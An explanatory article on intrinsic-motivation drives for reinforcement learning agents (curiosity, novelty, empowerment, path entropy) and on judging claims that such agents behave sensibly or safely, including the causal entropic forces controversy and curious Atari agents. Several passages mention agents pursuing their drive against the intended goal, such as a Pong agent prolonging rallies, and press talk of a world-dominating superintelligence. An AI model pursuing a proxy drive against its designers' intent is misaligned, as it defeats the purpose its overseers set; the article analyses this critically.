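# How to Evaluate Claims That Intrinsically Motivated Agents Behave Naturally or Sensibly

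## How curiosity, novelty and empowerment are defined

An intrinsically motivated agent is a computer program that learns how to act without being given a task. Its learning algorithm tries to maximize a drive instead of a score. A drive is a quantity that the agent computes from its own experience, actions or predictions. These agents sometimes do things that look purposeful. For example, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a "house" out of plants and crafting tables in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with no reward for building anything.

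We need to know which quantity the agent in such a scene was increasing before we can judge whether the drive leads to sensible conduct by itself, or whether an agent with that drive would be safe. Everyday words are a poor guide to this. "Curiosity" covers at least three quantities that can lead an agent to act in different ways, and "empowerment" covers two.

### Agents, rewards and horizons

At each time step, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and its environment moves to a new state. The state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The observation is the part of the state that the agent's sensors detect. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent receives a number called a reward at each step, and it learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected total of future rewards.

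Most algorithms give less weight to distant rewards. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps almost none. The horizon is how far ahead the agent looks. It can be a fixed number of steps n, or it can have no sharp cutoff, as with discounting, where 1/(1 − γ) gives a rough estimate of its length (100 steps in this example). A terminal state, such as death or a fallen pole, is one after which the agent can do nothing more. Training also involves chance, in the network's starting values and in the agent's early random moves. The seed fixes these random choices for one run, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce agents with different habits.

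*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) defines a reward as intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy or on the probabilities with which the environment changes state, and extrinsic if it depends on neither. For example, an extrinsic reward of ten points for eating an apple stays the same however much the agent has learned, while an intrinsic reward for surprise shrinks as the agent becomes harder to surprise.

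Nearly all the drives below are defined using the same few quantities from information theory. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log p. Base-2 logarithms give surprise in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss has a surprise of one bit. Natural logarithms give it in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise of a whole distribution. It is zero when the outcome is certain and log₂ n bits when n outcomes are equally likely. The mutual information I(X; Y) is how much learning X lowers the entropy of Y, on average.

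### Three quantities under the name of curiosity

Prediction-error curiosity rewards the agent for events that its own model of the world considered unlikely:

reward = −log p(next observation | past observations, action)

The agent seeks what it fails to predict. Many programs use a simpler version, in which a model f predicts the next state and the reward is the distance between the prediction and the actual next state, ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the drive this way. If we assume the prediction errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, the squared distance and the log probability differ only by constants.

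Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes how a reward for prediction error should work. The agent goes where its model is wrong, the model improves there, the reward shrinks, and the agent gets "bored" and moves on. He also saw a weakness, now called the noisy TV problem. Random parts of an environment never stop producing reward, because no model can predict them.

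His remedy was to pay for improvement. Learning progress rewards the fall in the model's error:

reward = expected error before learning from a step − expected error after it

In Schmidhuber's system, the agent seeks whatever it is getting better at predicting. One network makes predictions, a second estimates how reliable they are, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of changes in that estimate. Schmidhuber tested the system in a world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed. Prediction error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where there was something to learn.

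Information gain comes at the same idea from the side of belief. Let θ stand for the unknown rules of the environment. The drive is the expected fall in uncertainty about them:

information gain = H(θ | experience so far) − H(θ | experience so far and the next observation)

A curious agent seeks observations that change its beliefs about how the world works. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, measured this change over an agent's whole lifetime by calculating how much the record of play reduced uncertainty about which game image follows which. Large systems cannot store such beliefs exactly, so researchers commonly train several predictors, often five, on the agent's experience and reward actions whose outcomes they predict differently.

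Two examples show how surprise, information gain and learning progress differ. Suppose a lever always opens the same one of two doors, and the agent has no idea which. The first pull carries one bit of surprise and one bit of information gain, the model improves, and from the second pull onwards all three rewards are zero. Suppose instead that the lever tosses a coin the agent already knows to be fair. Every pull carries one bit of surprise, while information gain and learning progress stay at zero. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) argues that steady learning progress implies novelty and surprise, because a model can only keep improving on information it does not yet hold. The coin example shows that surprise does not imply learning progress.

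### Novelty and state entropy

A novelty drive ignores the model's predictions and looks at where the agent has been. In its simplest form it keeps a count of visits to each state and pays more for states with low counts. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) writes the reward as state surprise, −log p(s), where p(s) is how often the agent has met the state s. The average of that reward over all visits is the state entropy:

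H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

An agent that maximises the entropy of the states it visits spreads its time as evenly as it can over everything it can reach. Where states are too many to count, as with camera images, programs estimate how rare an observation is from its distance to the nearest earlier ones. Entropy drives differ from prediction-error drives in how they treat dull, out-of-the-way places. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, note that entropy drives push an agent to cover such places even when it could already predict what happens there.

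Researchers use these labels loosely. Random network distillation, a popular method, trains a network to predict the output of a second, fixed and random network for the current observation. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks with repetition. Keller and colleagues classify the method as curiosity because it uses a prediction error, while Matusch and colleagues classify it under the entropy of the agent's inputs because it rewards rare inputs. Both descriptions are right, which is a reason to ask for the formula when somebody reports that a "curious" agent did something remarkable.

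### Empowerment and a five by five grid

Empowerment measures control. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed treating an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent "sends" by choosing actions and "receives" through its own sensors. The n-step empowerment of a state is the capacity of this channel, meaning the largest amount of information that any way of choosing n actions can carry into what the agent senses n steps later:

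Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁ … Aₙ ; Sₙ | s), with the maximum over all distributions of action sequences

An empowered agent is one whose choices make a large difference that it can perceive. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2010) write the mutual information as H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A, s). The first term measures the variety of possible outcomes, and the second is the part of that variety that the actions do not determine. An agent with five buttons that each move it to a random place has many possible outcomes but no empowerment, because its choice of button doesn't affect where it is likely to land.

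For example, an agent on a grid of 25 cells can move in four directions or stay where it is. Every move succeeds, except that a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. From the centre, the agent can reach five cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. From a corner it can reach three, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore leaves the corner and heads for the middle, even though it gets no reward for being there.

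| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1.58 bits (3 cells) | 2.58 (6) | 3.32 (10) | 4.64 (25) |
| Middle of an edge | 2.00 (4) | 3.17 (9) | 3.81 (14) | 4.64 (25) |
| Next to the centre | 2.32 (5) | 3.58 (12) | 4.25 (19) | 4.64 (25) |
| Centre | 2.32 (5) | 3.70 (13) | 4.39 (21) | 4.64 (25) |

Whether the agent prefers the centre depends on how many steps ahead it looks. At one step, all nine inner cells tie, so it has no reason to prefer the centre to its neighbours. At two steps, the centre has the highest empowerment. At eight steps, every cell can reach every other, so empowerment is equal everywhere and gives the agent no reason to prefer any cell.

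Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a test problem on a grid of the same size, in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger and a random one in five moves goes in the wrong direction. Central cells again scored high and corners low. But a waiting passenger raised the value of its own cell and of those within two steps, because picking up the passenger gave the taxi another way to change its environment. Empowerment thus highlighted the cells a taxi driver would care about without using a reward, but the designers had supplied a pick-up action and a passenger to use it on.

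The formula counts only the effects that the agent can sense. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure of an agent's control over its environment and its ability to perceive that control. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that you are making a particular neuron fire. You never perceive this influence yourself, so it does not add to your empowerment. The variables a program uses to compute empowerment therefore determine which kinds of control count.

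A terminal state has zero empowerment because every action there has the same result. Some tendency to avoid death therefore follows from the definition whenever the agent could die within the horizon. Calculating empowerment exactly is practical only in small worlds. In large ones, programs learn an estimate, which is a lower bound on the true value in the work on Crafter.

### Having options and using them

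If the agent in the centre of the grid always stays there, it uses none of its 2.32 bits of available empowerment, because its behaviour never varies and so carries no information into the future. An agent in the corner that picks evenly among its three distinct outcomes uses all of its 1.58 bits. Ranking the two agents by available empowerment therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by how much they use.

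Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call these potential and effective empowerment. Their version replaces fixed sequences of actions with skills, which are policies that react to what happens, each with a label z. Effective empowerment is the information that the label carries about the states the agent later reaches:

effective empowerment of π at s = I(Z ; S₊ | s)

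S₊ is a future state drawn at random, with nearer times more likely according to the discount factor. Potential empowerment is the largest value effective empowerment can take over all sets of skills, so it depends only on the state. The paper illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain. Climbing to the summit and staying there, with every path down still open, maximises potential empowerment, while setting off down one path or another exercises effective empowerment. Matusch and colleagues described the contrast as "have many options" against "use many options", and measured the second.

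A claim about "an empowerment-maximising agent" can refer to either kind of empowerment. Most skill-learning methods maximise the effective kind from a given starting point. The Crafter agent has a separate policy for each kind. The first gathers options for a while, then the second takes over and uses them.

Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that having many options guarantees an agent some ability to adapt to new tasks only under certain conditions. In worlds with a finite number of states, high potential empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a task that the agent learns of only later, provided that the possible tasks are spread evenly in all directions. If the tasks are skewed, an empowered state may not help. In worlds with continuous states, empowerment can be arbitrarily high while the ability to adapt is arbitrarily small. Most physical environments are continuous, so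 the intuition that an agent with more options is better prepared may not hold in them.

### Path entropy

The last drive rewards variety along the whole future. Under the maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the value of a state s under a policy π is

V(s) = expected sum over t of γᵗ × [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first entropy is that of the agent's actions, weighted by α, which must be positive. The second is that of the state that follows, weighted by β, which may be zero. When β is zero, the agent is rewarded only for varying its actions, and when β is positive, it is also rewarded for being where the world is unpredictable. The paper shows that this is the only measure that rewards less probable paths more, changes smoothly with probability, and adds up over the parts of a path.

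The best policy under this drive chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp{[β H(S′ | s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)]/α}. Actions with equally good futures are therefore equally likely, and an action that leads to disaster almost never occurs. In a simulation of four rooms with food in the corners, an agent whose energy ran down over time roamed everywhere while it was well fed. When its energy ran low, it went to the food with little or no variation.

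The agent is cautious because the formula gives staying alive a much higher value than being dead. For an agent with five equally good actions at every step, α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99, staying alive is worth ln 5/(1 − 0.99), or about 161 nats. Being dead is worth zero, because the only "action" left is to remain dead. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the apparently goal-directed behaviour of these agents depends on this implicit survival constraint, which comes from how the modeller divides the system into actions and states. A small change to the formula also removes the preference for open ground. If the agent maximises the entropy of its actions relative to an even choice among those available, a state with five actions is worth no more in itself than a state with three.

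The drives lead to different behaviour on the 25-cell grid, which has 25 × 5 = 125 combinations of cell and move. Once the agent has learned them all, prediction error, learning progress and information gain are zero everywhere, so a curious agent has no reason to prefer any move. An agent that maximises state entropy keeps visiting all the cells, since entropy reaches its maximum of log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits when visits are spread evenly. One that maximises potential empowerment over two steps walks to the centre and stops. One that maximises path entropy moves at random, with a bias away from the walls if the program treats blocked moves as unavailable. If blocked moves still count as actions, the bias disappears because every cell offers five actions.

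### Where the drives came from

The three drives arose in different fields. Curiosity came from machine learning, where Schmidhuber's work of 1990 and 1991 sought a better way than random search to train a model of the world. Empowerment came from artificial life research, where Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a measure of an organism's prospects that did not have to be designed separately for each species. Their first experiments evolved sensors and actuators instead of steering an agent. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) developed the idea as a driving principle for organisms. Novelty came from evolutionary computing, where from 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley bred controllers for behaving differently from their predecessors and dropped the goal from the selection rule.

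The main practical use of these drives today is to prepare agents for later tasks. An agent explores under a drive, builds a world model (a learned simulator of its environment), and then learns a task with less practice. Keller and colleagues compared 24 drives used this way and found the curiosity family strongest overall, though no single drive was best everywhere. In Craftax, a fast version of Crafter, agents prepared with a drive that multiplies novelty within an episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of task practice, against 5.9 for an agent without preparation. The drives also serve as hypotheses about animals. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), for example, applies curiosity and empowerment drives to the behaviour of fruit flies. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes an AI system that would increase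 humans' power to reach a wide variety of goals, whereas the agents described above increase their own.

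## What it means to call an agent's behaviour natural or sensible

Calling an agent's behaviour "natural" or "sensible" can mean at least four things: that it looks purposeful to an observer, that it resembles what people or animals do, that it scores well on a task, or that the people it affects would accept it. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. A researcher can test whether behaviour looks purposeful by showing it to observers and asking them. A claim of resemblance needs records of people or animals in a similar situation, and a claim about scores needs a task and a scale. Acceptability depends on who is nearby and what they stand to lose, so nobody can judge it from a video of an agent alone in a simulation.

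Behaviour can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. On the 25-cell grid, an agent that maximises potential empowerment over two steps walks straight to the centre and stops. An observer would probably think it was heading there on purpose, but a person or a rat in an empty room wouldn't stand in the middle forever. An agent stuck in front of a noisy TV resembles a person who spends the evening flicking through channels, but it scores nothing if the task is to leave the room. A controller that keeps a pole upright with hundreds of tiny corrections a second gets a perfect score, though no human hand could move like that. A taxi that maximises potential empowerment could look attentive because it parks beside a waiting passenger to keep the option of a pick-up, yet fail to get the passenger home because it never uses that option.

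"Natural" often also suggests that nobody built the behaviour into the agent. That is a claim about causes, so testing it requires experiments that change the suspected cause.

### From a demonstration to a claim about safety

A demonstration is a run, video or figure that researchers offer as evidence that a drive produces a certain behaviour. To get from a demonstration to the conclusion that agents with that drive are safe, we have to accept six premises:

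1. **The behaviour occurs regularly.** A video shows one run, and an agent trained from another seed may do something else.
2. **The drive causes it.** The environment, the agent's body or the rule for ending a run might produce the same behaviour under many drives, or with no drive at all.
3. **It survives a change in how the state is described.** A programmer chooses the variables over which the agent computes its drive, and another reasonable choice might remove the behaviour.
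4. **It survives changes of noise, horizon and environment.** The agent will meet conditions that its designers did not try.
5. **The label fits.** If researchers call the behaviour "play" or "cooperation", it should have the features that make those words informative about people and animals.
6. **Sensible behaviour is safe behaviour.** Even an agent that deserves the label might harm somebody when its drive and that person's interests conflict.

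Strong evidence for one premise does not make up for weak evidence for another. Ten thousand identical runs would establish that a behaviour is regular, but not what causes it. Doubts about the individual premises also add up. If each premise had a probability of 0.8, given that the ones before it are true, the probability that all six are true would be 0.8⁶, or about 0.26.

The label is the easiest premise to overlook because it is usually part of the description of the result. A reader who learns that two disks "cooperated" has already accepted the label. A 2013 physics paper used several such labels for the movements of simulated disks, and the dispute that followed shows how much can depend on them.

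### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that simple physical systems can behave in sophisticated ways if a force pushes them towards states from which many different futures are possible. They defined the force in two steps. The first is the entropy of all the paths that the system might take from its present state X over a horizon τ:

S(X, τ) = −k × sum over all paths of Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

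Pr(path | X) is the probability that the system follows a particular path if it starts at X, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts entropy into physical units. (For continuous motion, the sum becomes an integral.) The force then points in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

F(X, τ) = T × gradient of S(X, τ)

The number T, which Wissner-Gross and Freer call the causal path temperature, sets the strength of the force. We can picture the calculation as a program that simulates many random futures from the present state, each beginning with a small random push. The program averages these pushes, giving more weight to those that make a greater diversity of long paths reachable. It applies the result as a force, lets the system move a little, and repeats the process.

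The force disappears if the horizon shrinks to zero, if nothing is random, or if the laws of motion are the same everywhere. No force therefore acts on a particle in endless empty space, and the designers have to add walls or some other unevenness to produce one.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In the first, the force pushed a particle in a box towards the centre, the point farthest from the walls. In the second, a pole hung from a cart. The force acted only on the cart, which swung the pole up and kept it balanced. They explain that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little energy. A pole that whirled round would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, so its range of speeds would be narrower.

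The third system was a "tool use puzzle" based on experiments with chimpanzees and crows. The force acted on a large disk, which stood for an animal. One small disk lay loose nearby, and another sat inside a tube too narrow for the large disk. The large disk hit the loose disk, which flew into the tube and knocked out the disk inside. The large disk could then bump into the freed disk directly, which Wissner-Gross and Freer describe as "a sort of 'play'". Their measure of path diversity covers every moving part, including the disks the force does not act on. Releasing the trapped disk therefore increases the measured diversity even if the large disk never touches it.

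The fourth was a "social cooperation puzzle", modelled on tests in which two animals must pull both ends of a rope to bring an object within reach. Two disks in separate compartments each had a handle, with a string connecting the two handles. Driven by separate forces, the disks lined up and pushed down on both handles together, which drew a third disk towards them. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling together moved the object much more strongly than pulling alone. They also made cooperation harder by giving the two disks uneven starting positions, so that a badly timed push would drag the string out of reach of one of them. Experimenters who test animals arrange their apparatus in the same way, so the puzzle's deliberate design is not a serious objection in itself.

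The behaviours also depended on how Wissner-Gross and Freer set the force. Interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energy, such as the energy needed to lift the pole, and the horizon was longer than the system's natural timescale. For the pole, that timescale was the time it takes to swing through a semicircle.

The balanced pole looks purposeful and would score well on a balancing task, but there is less evidence that its behaviour resembles a person's. Wissner-Gross and Freer remark that its wobble was "reminiscent" of the way people sway when they stand, and they connect pole balancing to walking on two legs and so to human evolution. The simulations don't show whether anyone would find the behaviour acceptable, because they contain no people it could affect.

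### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in his *Comment* on the paper, argues that the force it defines should be zero in its own examples. His derivation treats time as a series of short steps. At each step, the system moves to a place that depends on its present state, plus some random noise. The entropy of a whole path is then the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds:

S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + expected s₁(x₁) + … + expected s_{T−1}(x_{T−1})

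Here x₀ is the starting state, T is now the number of steps, and s is the entropy of the next state when the present one is known. The noise follows a bell curve, and the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width. For one noisy variable with variance ν, the entropy is

s = ½ ln(2πeν)

Gravity and the other forces move the centre of the curve, but they do not appear in this formula. If the noise is equally strong in every state, each term has the same value wherever the system starts, so the path entropy is the same everywhere. Its gradient is therefore zero, and it produces no force.

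A hanging pole and an upright pole have exactly the same path entropy, because path entropy depends on how many paths there are and how probable each one is, and each sequence of nudges produces one path from either position. The upright pole seems to have more futures because a tiny nudge decides which way it falls, but path entropy ignores how far apart the paths end. Empowerment can distinguish the two positions because it depends on which states the agent can reach and sense at the end of the horizon.

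Kappen allows for several ways round his result, one of which concerns walls. In a corridor of five cells, a particle moves left or right with equal probability, and we look two steps ahead. If a move into an end wall bounces the particle back into its cell, every step has two outcomes, so the path entropy is two bits everywhere and there is no force. If we instead delete all paths that cross a wall and count the remaining ones as equally likely, a particle in the middle cell has four paths (two bits), one in the next cell has three (1.58 bits), and one in an end cell has two (one bit). The path entropy now rises towards the middle, which produces a force towards the centre.

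Kappen argues that if the walls absorb paths in this way, the behaviour results entirely from the system's interaction with the walls. He adds that the collisions in all four examples are elastic, like the bounces in the first version of the corridor, and so should not change the entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer assume in their derivation that paths outside the allowed region have probability zero. This is true in both versions of the corridor, so we cannot tell from it whether they reflected those paths or removed them.

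Another way around the problem is to treat time as continuous. As the time steps get shorter, the path entropy grows without limit in magnitude and stops being well defined, so it can be replaced with a relative entropy, which compares the system's motion with a reference motion. Relative entropy does depend on the starting state and could produce a force, but it requires a choice of reference, and Kappen points out that the paper does not specify one. He also notes that his derivation may fail if some of the moving parts are hidden from the calculation. That might explain the two puzzles with disks, but not the box or the pole.

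The path entropy that maximum occupancy agents maximise escapes the objection, because the number of available actions can differ between states.

If Kappen is right, the entropy in the definition cannot be what kept the simulated pole upright. A program has to estimate path diversity from a limited number of sampled futures, and the estimate may vary between states even when the true entropy does not. For example, Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, later simulated up to 800 disks that each followed the force. They approximated the volume of a sampled path by how widely its points spread around their average position. Neighbouring disks block a path and reduce its spread, so the approximation varies from place to place even if the noise does not. Such a program can produce orderly movement,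 but that movement is evidence about the spread of sampled paths, not their entropy. This matters for the premise that the drive causes the behaviour, because a programmer who implemented the published definition exactly might get no such behaviour.

A second critic, Canessa (2013), wrote in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* that he had published the main relations between force and entropy a decade earlier. He called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true", because another statistical approach could describe the same systems. His objection concerns the theory and who published it first, not the simulated behaviours.

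### The dispute in the press

The claims became stronger when the work reached the public. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) quotes Wissner-Gross as calling the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". He also said of Entropica, the software that ran the simulations, "It actually self-determines what its own objective is." This is misleading, because the formula fixed the program's objective as path entropy from the start. The researchers also chose the horizon, the strength of the force and the parts it acted on. They gave no specific instruction such as "keep the pole upright", which is interesting but supports a much weaker claim than that the software chose its own goal.

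The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the work in the *New Yorker* in May 2013. They called the physics "make-believe", because real particles do not gather in the middle of a box, and described the four simulations as toy problems that gave no reason to expect success in practical AI. They also argued that keeping options open is a poor account of intelligence. An ape that prefers grapes to cucumbers takes the grapes rather than waiting to preserve the choice, and people who marry deliberately give up options without being irrational. They also raised a concern directly relevant to safety, that they saw no general way to make such a system do what its programmer intended.

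The science writer Philip Ball (2013), in *Entropy strikes at the New Yorker*, thought that Marcus and Davis had misread the paper. In his view, Wissner-Gross and Freer were asking what would happen if such a force existed, not claiming that ordinary particles obey it. Physicists often study toy models because a very simple case can be instructive. He also took the paper to claim only that one simple rule can produce behaviour that looks intelligent, not that all intelligent behaviour follows that rule. In an earlier description of the work, Ball had said that there was no real reason why the force should control the disks, and that the researchers "just imposed that property".

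A week later, in *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) partly changed his mind. He still found the paper sober and interesting, but he had now watched a promotional video for Entropica, which was also the name of Wissner-Gross's new company. The video compared the cooperating disks with cooperating animals and advertised the software as able to make money by trading stocks "without being told to do so". Ball asked whether it had really made money or had just done reasonably well in a simple market simulation. He thought that showing real animals beside the disks implied that the model explained the animals' behaviour. He also quoted Wissner-Gross's statement that the forces offer a new biophysical model "for explaining sophisticated intelligent behavior in human and nonhuman animals". Ball observed that this could be read as a claim about real minds or about a useful analogy.

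Ball and his opponents were partly judging different claims. Ball was defending the claim that a simple rule produces behaviour that looks intelligent, which the simulations support. Marcus and Davis were attacking the claim that the rule explains intelligence or provides a way to build it, and four simulations are very little evidence for that. Davis attributed the disagreement to their professions. He told Ball that physicists value a short equation that yields something like elementary intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want theories with more explanatory or computational power and care little about brevity.

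The grapes example counts against an agent whose only aim is to keep its options open, but less so against one that keeps them open as a means to something else. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), for instance, uses the cart and pole to illustrate how an AI system can increase its ability to maximise utility by keeping more future actions available. Such an agent would take the grapes, because it kept its options open in order to get them.

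The same simulations also suggested danger to some readers. Wissner-Gross had spoken of particles "trying to take control of the world", and the website io9 connected his theory with a superintelligence that dominates the planet. Ball assumed Wissner-Gross meant only that a particle tends to rearrange its immediate surroundings. Without any new data, people saw cooperation or conquest in the same moving disks, depending on the words that came with them.

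### Why observers see too much purpose

People readily see intentions in moving shapes. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, and many told a story about a bully, a fight and an escape. The disks in the tool use and cooperation puzzles are similar to these shapes. A viewer's impression that the disks are trying to reach something is therefore weak evidence that they are, because viewers have such impressions even when an animator has planned every movement.

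In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a cart with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each back wheel. If each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side, the cart turns away from a lamp. If the wires cross, it turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. Braitenberg said that the first cart seems cowardly and the second aggressive, although they differ only in their wiring. He concluded that inventing a machine with interesting behaviour is much easier than working out its mechanism by watching it. People who watch a machine from outside tend to imagine a more complicated mechanism than the real one.

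Students of animal behaviour adopted a rule for this problem a century ago, now called Morgan's canon. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. His own dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head, which looked like insight to a visitor, but Morgan had watched the dog learn the trick by accident and repetition. The canon puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the higher faculty. It does not show that the simpler explanation is true, and Morgan later added that a higher faculty is a fair explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

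Work that followed the 2013 paper shows why such a rule is useful for artificial agents. Hornischer and colleagues call their simulated disks "cognitive agents", and define cognitive competence as an agent's ability to maximise the number of hypothetical moves open to it. As the disks sampled future paths over longer distances, they formed short chains, then a maze-like pattern and finally a network of cells. The label "cognitive" comes from the definition, not from these patterns or anything else the disks did.

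In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Andrecut (2025) obtained long chains without foresight. His agents wander at random on a square grid. Each senses only its neighbouring cells and stays still while it touches at least two other agents. The agents collect into branching chains, which connect one side of the grid to the other once about 46 per cent of the cells are occupied, compared with about 59 per cent when agents are scattered at random and fixed in place. Andrecut attributes the clustering to an attractive force that arises from entropy, but his stopping rule may explain it more simply. Four agents that happen to form a two-by-two block each touch two others, so none can move again, and other agents run into such blocks and stop there. His result shows that chains alone are not evidence of foresight. It does not show that foresight was irrelevant in the simulations of Hornischer and colleagues,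 which produced different patterns.

We can even read the causal entropic principle without supposing that the agent aims at anything or cares about its options. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats the principle as a statement about our own ignorance. We do not know which of the available paths an animal will take, so we give each one the same probability. If more of those paths begin with a left turn than with a right turn, we should expect the animal to turn left.

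### Simple causes and real behaviour

Behaviour with a simple cause is still real. The pole stayed up, which is enough for an engineer who needs it upright. Ball compares the case with bacteria that swim towards food by following a chemical gradient. Many biologists are willing to call this rudimentary cognition, and they are not refuted because people sometimes ignore a smell they like. Human cooperation also has physical causes, and we still call it cooperation after somebody identifies them. If a simple mechanism had all the features we care about in cooperation, we would learn that cooperation is simpler than we thought.

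We therefore need to know which features a behaviour has, and the simplicity of its cause doesn't tell us that. A label is useful because it lets us predict what the agent will do in cases we haven't seen. If we say that a crow uses a stick as a tool, we expect it to choose a stick of a suitable length and to leave the stick alone when there is no food to reach. We can test the large disk in the same way by putting two loose disks beside the tube, one of them too wide to fit, and counting how often it strikes each. We can then empty the tube and repeat the test. If the large disk hits the wide disk as often as the narrow one, or keeps driving disks into an empty tube, then "tool use" led us to wrong predictions, and a better description would have been "it collides with loose objects, and one of the collisions released another object".

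The animal experiments behind the cooperation puzzle included tests of this kind. Amanda Seed, Nicola Clayton and Nathan Emery reported in 2008 that pairs of rooks could pull a string together to get food, but that a bird that reached the apparatus before its partner usually pulled at once instead of waiting. In 2011 Joshua Plotnik and colleagues found that elephants did wait for a delayed partner, and that they tended not to pull when the partner could not reach its end of the rope. Both species had pulled together successfully, so a video of the successful trials would have missed this difference. Because of it, the word "cooperation" is more informative about the elephants than about the rooks.

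Wissner-Gross and Freer cite both studies. The disks started at uneven positions and so had to time the first push, which tests coordination to some extent. The paper mentions further control experiments in a supplement but itself describes no trial in which one disk arrives late or has no handle to push. It reports that two disks, each under its own force, lined up and pushed at the same moment in an apparatus that rewarded this. A disk that would push just as hard without a partner also fits that description, and nobody would call it cooperative.

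## Whether the behaviour comes from the drive or from the environment

An agent can only act on its drive in a particular environment, so its behaviour depends on both. To find out how much each contributes, we have to change one and keep the other the same. If we replace the drive with something simpler and the behaviour remains, the behaviour did not depend on that drive. If we keep the drive but rearrange the environment and the behaviour disappears, the original environment was responsible for part of it.

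Suppose an agent with a novelty drive starts at one end of a long corridor with a door at the other. It has already seen the near end, so it walks to the far end and out through the door. An observer would say that it wanted to leave. In an open field, the same agent would wander in all directions.

An environment can also make an agent look prudent by sending it back to familiar ground whenever it fails, or by permanently cutting off its reward. Video games often do one or the other, and many are laid out like the corridor.

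### Curious agents in video games

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on prediction-error curiosity alone in 54 environments. These included 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a simulated four-legged robot and a juggling task. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to measure how well the agents played. They also received no signal that an episode had ended.

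The curious agents scored higher than a random player in 70 or 75 per cent of the 48 Atari games, depending on how the program encoded the screen. This was almost certainly not luck, because if curiosity were equally likely to help or hurt in each game, an agent would beat the random player in 36 or more games only about once in 2,800 attempts. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

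Burda and colleagues suggest that game design partly explains the agent's behaviour. Designers are good at using new things to guide players through a game, so an agent that seeks novelty will often make progress too. In Super Mario Bros., new scenery appears as the player advances through a level. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Breaking a brick earns points and also leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder for the agent to predict.

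In Pong, the curious agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising bounces rather than points. To find out how much of its play depended on the game's scripted opponent, the researchers let a curious agent control both paddles. The rallies became so long that they broke the Atari emulator, which began cycling through random background colours. Such rallies might look impressive, but winning at Pong requires ending them. In some other games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play.

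The 75 per cent figure therefore measures how well curiosity suits a set of games that people designed to hold players' attention. We can't infer from it how often curiosity would lead to success in a warehouse or a hospital, where nobody has placed novelty along the route to the goal.

The researchers left out the end-of-episode signal because it can reveal the task. They note that an agent can reach a high score in Breakout if it receives one point for every step it stays alive and nothing once it dies. We therefore can't determine from a good Breakout score alone whether an agent is curious or just rewarded for surviving.

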